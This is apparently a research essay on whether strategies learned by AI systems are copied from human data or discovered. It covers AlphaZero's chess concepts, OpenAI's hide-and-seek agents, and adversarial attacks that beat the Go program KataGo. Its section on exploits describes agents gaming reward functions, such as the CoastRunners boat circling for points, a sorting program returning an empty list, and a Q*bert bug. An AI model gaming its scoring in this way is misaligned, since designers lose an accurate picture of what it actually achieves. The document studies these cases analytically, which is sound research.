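A probe can succeed because the network represents something that tends to accompany the human concept rather than the concept itself, and success does not show that the network uses the information. Probes also find only concepts that researchers have already defined. Still, the overlap with human chess cannot be explained by imitation of human play. In the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the researchers stress that the program had never seen a human game and that nothing in its objective rewarded human-like play.

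AlphaZero's choice of first moves also developed differently from that of human players. Almost all recorded games from before 1800 begin with 1. e4, a two-square advance of the king's pawn, and players later broadened their choices. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves with entropy, which is zero if a player always makes the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 are equally likely. For human players, entropy rose from 0.33 bits in the years 1400–1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. In three AlphaZero runs, it fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02.

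Some of this contrast was inevitable, because a random network starts near maximum entropy, which can only fall. The early human figure also comes from just 135 surviving games. A more informative difference appeared in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which Black has two main replies of similar quality, the traditional 3...a6 and the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6. Experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it fashionable. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two runs gave the traditional reply probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%, while the other two gave the Berlin 92.8% and 88.9%. AlphaZero could therefore reach either human answer, depending on chance events in training.

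### Why a match does not prove copying

These results weaken the common argument that a language model copied its strategy if the strategy appears in human text. All 12 of AlphaZero's openings appear in human databases, but AlphaZero copied none of them. Finding a strategy in human data shows only that a model trained on that data could have copied it.

Finding a model's strategy in the human record is stronger evidence of copying when such a match would be unlikely without copying. If the model copied the strategy from people, a match is certain. If optimisation produced it, the probability of a match is the share of such strategies that people had already found. If that share is 80%, as it might be in an old and heavily studied game, a match favours copying by a factor of only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If people had found only 5% of the strategies that optimisation tends to produce, the factor would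 be 20.

Convergence is likely when a task has few good solutions and people have spent a long time looking for them, as with chess and many standard problems in mathematics and programming. It is much less likely for details that the task leaves open, so a shared mistake or arbitrary choice is better evidence of copying than a shared success. Two students who both write that 17 × 23 = 391 may have worked separately, but if both write 381, a teacher will suspect copying. The language model that kept rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game, even after a rule change made this costly, showed a human pattern that the reward did not explain.

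The Ruy Lopez runs suggest another test, which is to train a system several times and compare the strategies it settles on. If two strategies are equally good, a learner without demonstrations may settle on different ones in different runs, while a learner that copies people should tend towards whichever is more common in its data. Four runs of one program are too few to establish this as a general rule. Repeated training runs of a large language model are expensive, but they would provide information that a text search can't.

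If a solution appears many times in a language model's pretraining text, copying is a plausible explanation even before anyone examines the details. Programs trained without human data have rediscovered human strategies in games, so a match alone doesn't prove copying, but these cases don't make independent discovery the default explanation for language models.

Failure to find the strategy in human data is stronger evidence, but only if the search was thorough. Even then, it is evidence only about the strategy as a whole, because a model can still have learned the components from people and combined them in a new way. An investigator therefore needs a way to measure how far a strategy departs from human practice.

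### Measuring novelty inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, they did not start from a list of human concepts.

They represented a concept as a vector, a direction in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that the search had also considered. They then looked for a vector **v** that satisfied

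**v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ holds the activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ those along a worse one. A vector that satisfies this condition measures something that is at least as strong in the good line throughout. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Among all the vectors that met the conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple.

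The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This made the concepts more likely to be advanced ones that the program had learned late in training.

The researchers next asked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games lacked. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network, then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it covers. At layer 19, near the end of the network's main body, the activations from human games had a rank of 7,857 and those from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269, about 5% more. At layer 23, which helps select the move, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771.

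At the input, AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank than the human games, 728 against 730, so more varied inputs do not explain AlphaZero's greater rank. That greater rank is still only indirect evidence of new knowledge, because the network had trained on games like AlphaZero's own and may have learned to distinguish those positions more finely than human ones. It also does not identify which directions are useful or new.

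For individual concepts, Schut and colleagues therefore defined a novelty score. They extracted a set of basis vectors, or main directions, from the human games and another from AlphaZero's games. They then tested how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

novelty = min_β ‖**v** − Σᵢ βᵢ**h**ᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σᵢ γᵢ**a**ᵢ‖²

Here **h**ᵢ are the human basis vectors and **a**ᵢ are AlphaZero's, with the same number of each. The coefficients β and γ make each reconstruction as close as possible, so each term is the remaining squared error.

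For example, suppose the concept is **v** = (3, 4), the only basis vector from the human games is (1, 0), and the only one from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human games is (3, 0), which misses (0, 4), for an error of 4² = 16. The best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), which misses (3, 0), for an error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do, not that the concept is absent from human play. In the example, the human direction still accounts for the 3 in (3, 4), and the score would be the same if people used part of the concept every day. The comparison also uses only the games grandmasters played, so it can miss ideas they knew about but rejected, or wrote about but didn't use.

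The researchers first filtered the concepts for usefulness. A useful concept should help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right move in positions it has not seen. To check this, they took an earlier version that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The requirement to find such a weak version removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every number of basis vectors they tried, which removed 27.1% of those left. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

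The surviving concepts are hard to put into words. In one position, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move 9. Be3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen for long-term advantage, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both standard ideas in chess, but their combination in this position surprised the experts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones. They suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's piece values came close to the conventional ones. That is compatible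 with this suggestion, because those values are averages over many positions and a queen may be worth giving up in a particular one.

### Testing the concepts on grandmasters

To see whether people could learn these concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts to them.

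| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and calls it statistically significant. A sign test, which counts only whether performance on each concept rose or fell, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the evidence is weaker than the average suggests.

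The study also had no control group that practised on other difficult positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. The researchers raise this possibility. Puzzle difficulty could also have differed between rounds, although the researchers assigned puzzles to rounds at random. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

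The first round is more informative about novelty than the later improvement. Before any teaching, some of the strongest players in the world chose AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time. The researchers had selected difficult positions, so this does not measure how often AlphaZero differs from champions in ordinary games. Players who missed a move may also have known the idea behind it. But the low score, together with comments such as "something new" and "not natural", suggests that these plans were at least not standard grandmaster practice.

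Standard practice can change after a machine discovery. Splitting was an unusual opening play when TD-Gammon recommended it, but within a few years nearly every expert played it. People still discuss move 37 as an example of superhuman play. A language model trained on recent text could reproduce either play from human sources, even though a machine made the original discovery or brought it to experts' attention. To judge whether a language model's strategy is new, an investigator has to compare it with the human record up to the model's training cutoff, including what people have written about earlier programs.

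## Tracing how a strategy arose during training: the hide-and-seek agents

Some tasks have no human record to compare a strategy with. Nobody had played the simulated version of hide-and-seek that OpenAI built for its agents, so there were no expert games to search. People have long built barricades and climbed over them, but that doesn't show how the agents came to do so. An investigator can instead follow the agents through training, find out when each strategy appeared, and ask why it began to earn more reward at that point.

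The best-documented case is in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of hiders and seekers from scratch by reinforcement learning and recorded six stages of strategy and counter-strategy.

### The game and its rewards

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains two ramps, three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them elongated), and randomly placed, immovable walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

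A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. On each later step, the hiders receive +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10. Agents receive no reward specifically for using boxes or ramps.

The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the action has a positive *advantage*, A, and training makes it more probable. PPO maximises the average of

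min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε set to 0.2, the clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action with a probability of 0.10 has a positive advantage, PPO therefore gains nothing by raising its probability above 0.12 in that update. Strategies have to develop gradually from things the agents already do some of the time.

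Training multiplies a reward's value by 0.998 for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 82% of its value. Hiders can therefore learn preparations that earn reward only once the seekers are free to move.

### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues call the process an *autocurriculum*, meaning that competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other. The totals in the table are approximate; the count for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from the paper.

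| Stage | Total episodes | What the agents do | Why the earlier strategy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Random movement neither finds opponents nor avoids them |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter | Seekers get better at chasing, so running no longer keeps hiders out of sight |
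| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | Chasing is useless against a locked shelter, but the shelter is open at the top |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building | A shelter alone does not keep out seekers who can move a ramp |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter | Seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and the hiders have left some boxes unlocked |
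| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Locking only the ramps leaves boxes for surfing |

Box surfing is possible because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are not touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on and then moves, the box moves too.

The paper gives a second figure for ramp defence. In a passage on computing requirements, Baker and colleagues state that the default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach this stage. The two counts agree, because each episode lasts 240 steps. The paper does not explain why 132.3 million differs from the earlier figure of 110 million, but the two probably measure different things. The 110 million is the sum of three rounded intervals and marks roughly when the hiders began to learn the defence. The 132.3 million comes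 from an experiment that timed how long different settings took to reach it, which OpenAI describes in its own account as time to convergence.

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the researchers, who had predicted chasing, hiding and forts and believed that ramp defence would be the last stage. Box surfing and the defence against it did surprise them, so only these two stages count as unanticipated strategies, although surf defence is fairly easy to predict once someone has seen surfing.

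Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, more than twice as many episodes as ramp defence itself took to appear. If the researchers had stopped training when they thought the agents had finished developing new strategies, they would have reported four stages. So if a strategy hasn't appeared by the end of training, that is weak evidence that the reward does not favour it.

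### Testing the explanation for each stage

Measurements that Baker and colleagues took during three training runs give some support to their explanation of each stage. These are useful because plausible reasons are easy to invent afterward. When fort building began, hiders moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation phase. Ramp movement during the main phase rose when seekers started using ramps, and the number of boxes locked during preparation rose again after surfing appeared.

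The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than single hiders did, and teams of three locked 36% more. An investigator who looked only for jumps in reward could have missed this stage.

Changing the reward gives stronger evidence about causes. In one variant, hiders could also earn points by eating food in the centre of the arena, but only while hidden. They learned to build their forts around the food. In another, each piece of food was replaced after being eaten by a new one elsewhere in a central square. The hiders built forts large enough to cover the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The position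 and size of the forts therefore depended on which rewards were worth pursuing.

These variants changed the reward rather than the opponents. To test the autocurriculum, researchers could train hiders against seekers frozen before they learned to surf. If the hiders still learned to lock every box, surfing could not be the reason. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) used a related design, in which a hider learned to avoid a seeker that followed handwritten rules. The researchers then changed the setup to find out what caused the hider's behaviour.

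### What the result depended on

The progression needed a lot of experience per update. The default batch size was 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. Halving it made little difference to the number of episodes required, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never reached ramp defence. The paper says these runs never converged, but OpenAI's account adds that they had a limited number of episodes, so longer training might have succeeded.

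Baker and colleagues also report that fewer stages emerged as they made the arena less random. Their results point to the walls in particular. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages. Teams of one reached only two, and in most of these cases the hiders ran away while holding boxes as shields. But removing the walls also took away surfaces to build against, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of randomness from the effect of having walls.

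Two smaller design choices could greatly increase the experience the agents needed. One was the minimum number of elongated boxes, and the other was giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared with its team.

The agents' progress also depended on the critic, which received the full state of the arena during training, including objects that the agents could not see. When the critic was limited to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps. The policy used only each agent's own observations and memory, so the critic's extra information was not available during play.

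These settings affect whether the agents learn to build a fort or jump from a ramp in a practical amount of training time, though none of them shows the agents either strategy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how common suitable conditions are.

### Did the designers select the behaviour?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the arena had no boundary in the earliest versions. Hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, so the seekers never saw them. The OpenAI team then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings describes endless running as a rare outcome when there is no penalty, so it is unclear how often this happened. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted creative strategies like those a person might try.

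One could object that designers who keep revising an environment until interesting behaviour appears are selecting the behaviour themselves, even though they never demonstrate it.

The objection weakens claims about how often such behaviour arises. If 5% of possible environments would produce impressive strategies, a team that tried 50 chosen at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Readers who saw only the successful environment would overestimate how easily reward leads to tool use. The three training runs do not remove this problem, because they all used the environment that the team had settled on.

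Selection is a much weaker explanation of where a strategy came from. Designers can't choose an environment because agents build forts in it until some agents have already done so, and selection doesn't explain how those agents learned to build them. In this experiment, they learned through training on the visibility reward.

Designers can also influence behaviour before any selection takes place. Baker and colleagues put ramps in an arena with walls, and gave hiders a locking action and 96 undisturbed steps to use it. Using a ramp to climb a wall is close to the ramp's intended purpose. These choices should count as human inputs, and they make the first four stages less impressive as discoveries.

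Box surfing is harder to explain this way, because the designers had not realised it was possible and so could not have built the arena to encourage it. After seeing it, they left it in, whereas they had put a stop to running away. That decision affected what the published agents do, but the agents had already found the strategy by then.

In another of the team's games, hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from seekers. After about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with elongated boxes. Baker and colleagues call this behaviour "completely surprising". They had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never did.

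More recent work automates the designer's role. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model that processes images and text receives recordings of the agents' play and recommends the next "interesting" task. The model learned from human data, so human ideas of what is interesting can shape the training even if the agents never see a human demonstration. Anyone assessing a strategy learned this way should list the model among the human inputs.

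### Comparison with curiosity-driven agents

If the arena itself led agents to build forts, other kinds of reward should produce forts too. Baker and colleagues tested agents that received rewards for novelty instead of for hiding or seeking. The simplest version counted how often training had reached each state S and paid a reward of

0.1 / √N(S)

where N(S) is the count. The first visit to a state earns 0.1, and the hundredth earns 0.01.

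The results depended on what counted as a state. When a state included only the boxes' positions, a single agent learned to move around the arena and push boxes to new places. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less. A more sophisticated method, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a second network predicts badly, did slightly better with the full set of observations. Even so, OpenAI describes the curiosity-driven agents as moving objects in a seemingly undirected way, whereas the hiders built shelters.

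This is evidence that the objects and physics were not enough to produce forts without competition. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that competition is a better way to learn skills relevant to people, because the team had revised the arena with hide-and-seek in mind, not curiosity. Hiders also had an obvious use for barriers because they were rewarded for staying out of sight, whereas agents rewarded for novelty had no reason to leave a finished shelter standing.

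### The transfer tests and "tool use"

Baker and colleagues describe the agents as using tools and intentionally changing their environment. To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with agents trained on the tasks from scratch and with curiosity-driven agents that were also trained further.

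| Test | Task | Result of pretraining in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right before disappearing behind walls | Slightly worse than pretraining with curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
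| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

In the shelter test, the most revealing one, agents that had practiced building shelters for hundreds of millions of games were slightly slower to learn to enclose a cylinder than agents with no experience. OpenAI concluded that the agents could not use their building skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training. The researchers conjecture that the skill is entangled with the rest of what the network learned about hide-and-seek.

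They also ran the tests on agents from each of the six stages. Performance on lock and return improved at every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. This suggests that memory and navigation improved during training. On the two building tasks, however, the stage made little difference. Agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had learned to build forts, use ramps and surf. Agents were best at counting hidden objects in the first stage and then got worse.

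The agents were more flexible within the game itself. They had trained with at most three hiders, but they coped with four to six without further training, and their reward fell only gradually. Adding more boxes than they had seen in training made even less difference.

The fort builders and ramp users were using tools, if tool use means moving an object to achieve an effect that the agent could not achieve otherwise. When applied to animals and people, the term often also suggests some understanding of what the tool does, which should carry over to a new problem. The agents showed no sign of this in the shelter test. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asked whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one particular niche, as evolution can, or to produce the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The transfer results look more like fitting to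 a niche. Igor Mordatch, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised that way.

This does not affect the conclusion about where the strategies came from, because optimisation can produce a narrow routine that works in only one game.

### Later versions of the experiment

Later studies have reproduced parts of the progression. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the first four stages in a simpler arena with one room, one box and one ramp, where the original team had also found only those four. Its method restarts games from positions where the agents' value estimates are uncertain or changing fast, and it needed half as much experience as ordinary self-play. At the fort-building stage,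 it mostly started hiders inside the room, and at the ramp stage it favoured starting seekers close to the walls. This supports the idea that the original agents were slow partly because they were rarely in a position to learn the next step. Yi Wu worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents and reported both chasing and fort building. They rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows, so the study does not test whether forts can arise from a visibility reward alone. They also used a sequence of increasingly difficult levels, without which the hiders only learned to run away. The paper says fort building took 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million "steps" in the original study, but the original figure counts episodes of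 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps.

A full replication would now take far less computing time. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run at 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. They estimated that the whole progression would require 115 billion steps, or about 480 million episodes, and take about a day and a half. They projected this time from the simulator's speed and did not report training agents through all the stages.

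*AgentGarten* (2026) instead used agents that had already learned from human data. One hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model, received images of the arena and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they wrote notes for use in later rounds. The hider built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively.

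The researchers caution that this comparison does not measure how efficiently the two systems learn, because the pretrained agents started with knowledge of objects, tools and geometry. The model's training data may also have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which was widely reported. The training history of the original agents shows them progressing from random movement to building forts and using ramps, without human examples. The notes show what the pretrained agents tried and how they corrected their mistakes, but the idea of using a ramp could have come from pretraining.

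## Telling a sound strategy from an exploit, a blind spot or a private convention

A learner can find a strategy that nobody taught it and nobody had played before, and the strategy can still be bad. Training reinforces whatever earned reward in a particular environment, against particular opponents and alongside particular partners. A strategy that works only because of one of these will fail when that part of the setting changes.

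| Failure | The strategy works only | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | because of a flaw in the environment or the scoring rule | Change details that should not matter to the intended task |
| Blind spot | against opponents like those in training | Bring in an opponent that has trained to beat the learner |
| Private convention | with partners that share the learner's habits | Pair the learner with people, or with agents from a separate training run |

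### Exploits and the designers' intentions

Many well-documented exploits come from digital evolution, in which a computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the highest-scoring ones and randomly changes the copies. Like reinforcement learning from scratch, it needs a score but no demonstrations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 accounts from researchers whose programs had surprised them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues chose these from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so the accounts show what can happen but not how often.

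OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which a reinforcement learning agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. This case is in the last row below, and the other rows come from Lehman and colleagues.

| Task | What earned a high score | What the designers intended | What the learner did |
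|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a simulated creature | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Walking or crawling | Grew tall and rigid, then fell over |
| Making a simulated creature jump | Height reached by the block that started lowest | Jumping | Stood on a long pole and somersaulted, which swung its foot into the air |
| Repairing a sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that sorts | Always returned an empty list |
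| Braking an aircraft on a carrier | Low forces on the aircraft and pilot | A smooth, fast stop | Applied a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero |
| Playing the Atari game Q*bert | Game points | Completing levels | Triggered a bug that gave points without moving on to the next level |
| Racing in CoastRunners | Hitting targets | Finishing the race quickly | Circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared |

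The CoastRunners boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally. Training had found a better way to earn points, but it was a mistake to assume that points measured how well the boat raced.

DeepMind (2020) explains the case in terms of reward shaping, which means giving rewards for progress towards a goal. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is *potential-based*. In that form, the designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and a move from *s* to *s′* earns

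F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount for delay. If γ is 1, these rewards cancel around a closed loop, so a boat that returned to its starting state would gain nothing. The points for targets did not cancel, and each lap of the lagoon earned three more. OpenAI had not added these points to help the agent learn, however, because they were the game's own score.

An investigator can test for an exploit by changing something that the intended task does not depend on. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated agents had to learn which items were food and which were poison. They succeeded even though their networks ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food with poison, so an agent could do well by treating each item as the opposite of the last one. Putting the items in random order removed this shortcut.

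What to change depends on what the strategy is for. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that could tell two signals apart, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of one chip. Relying on those quirks is a serious failure if the design has to work on other chips, but not if one working device is enough.

Some strange strategies do well on such tests. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots that had to reach a light, to see whether evolution would produce a standard design that steers smoothly towards it. Some robots spun their way there instead. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the standard design could not adjust quickly enough, and it was less affected by differences between individual robots.

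"Creative" and "exploit" can describe the same process. Lehman and colleagues define creativity as inventing something original and effective, and the empty list fits this definition if "effective" means scoring well. In another of their cases, a team searched for a six-legged robot's fastest walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought walking would be impossible if no foot ever touched the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The creature on the pole also turned upside down to satisfy a measurement, yet Lehman and colleagues call the pole a "cheat" and list elbow walking among the valid solutions. Both came from random variation and selection by score, but they differ in whether they gave the researchers what they wanted.

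Calling a strategy an exploit gives no reason to doubt that the learner discovered it, even if the strategy breaks the laws of physics. The learner trained under the simulator's laws, not the real ones the designers had in mind. For instance, the hide-and-seek arena allowed box surfing, which would be impossible in a real room.

An exploit is sometimes good evidence of discovery. The Q*bert bug raised the best reported score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug, so a player is unlikely to have demonstrated it. OpenAI's post suggests training on human demonstrations as one remedy for exploits. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so demonstrations can convey that intention even though the score leaves it out.

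### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early versions. As it improved, it faced stronger versions, and KataGo was given more search. The adversary's own tree search was like AlphaZero's, except that it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

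The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which won all 1,048 games against KataGo with the rule and without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the ordinary version when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

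The adversary loses to amateur Go players, while KataGo beats professionals, who are far stronger. The adversary must therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go.

That weakness concerns large groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

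People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the method against several other strong Go programs, so the attack is a general idea rather than a lucky sequence of moves.

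Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. Years of success against ordinary opponents are therefore weak evidence that a program has no blind spots.

### Why the defences failed

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 simulations.

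In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined later versions of this defence and tried two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
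| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer network | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The other attacks all use rings. The differences between the rings are subtle to a human and make them no harder to defend against, but what KataGo learned from training against one ring did not carry over well to the next.

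The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender ran 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but new attacks keep working.

One proposal is that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer program had the same weakness, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. When a program plays only itself, its opponent makes the same misjudgement and is unlikely to attack a ring, so the mistake rarely loses a game. This would explain why separately trained programs share the weakness, but the researchers did not test it by changing how the program found opponents.

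### Chess positions outside AlphaZero's experience

Unusual puzzles can reveal blind spots without a trained adversary. The mathematician Roger Penrose devised a chess position in which Black's pieces are stronger but awkwardly placed. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* explains that an experienced human can hold a draw as White, but powerful chess programs judged Black to be clearly ahead.

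Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on 53 puzzles of this sort, the Penrose set, and on a smaller "Challenge" set of puzzles that trick chess programs. A version with reduced training solved 3.64% of the Penrose set and 11.76% of the Challenge set, even with a million simulations per position. The researchers then let it start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96.23% of the Penrose set and 76.47% of the Challenge set.

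The learning method could therefore handle most of these positions once it had practised them. How well it did on new positions depended on how similar they were to the ones it had trained on. AlphaZero solved 88% of the remaining puzzles after training on a random part of the Penrose set, but 12% when it trained on variations of one Penrose position and was tested on variations of another.

Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of ten AlphaZero players within one network. Nine received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. This reward fell to zero once they differed by a set amount, so they could then concentrate on winning. The team solved 56.6% of the Penrose set and more than twice as many Challenge puzzles as AlphaZero alone.

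The most generous team score counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it, so it depends on knowing the answer. In a fairer test, the researchers chose a player for each opening based on other games, and the team gained about 50 Elo points over AlphaZero, winning 57% to AlphaZero's 43%. Different players evidently had different weaknesses, so disagreement among separately trained learners is a useful sign that one may have a blind spot.

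### Why cooperation creates private conventions

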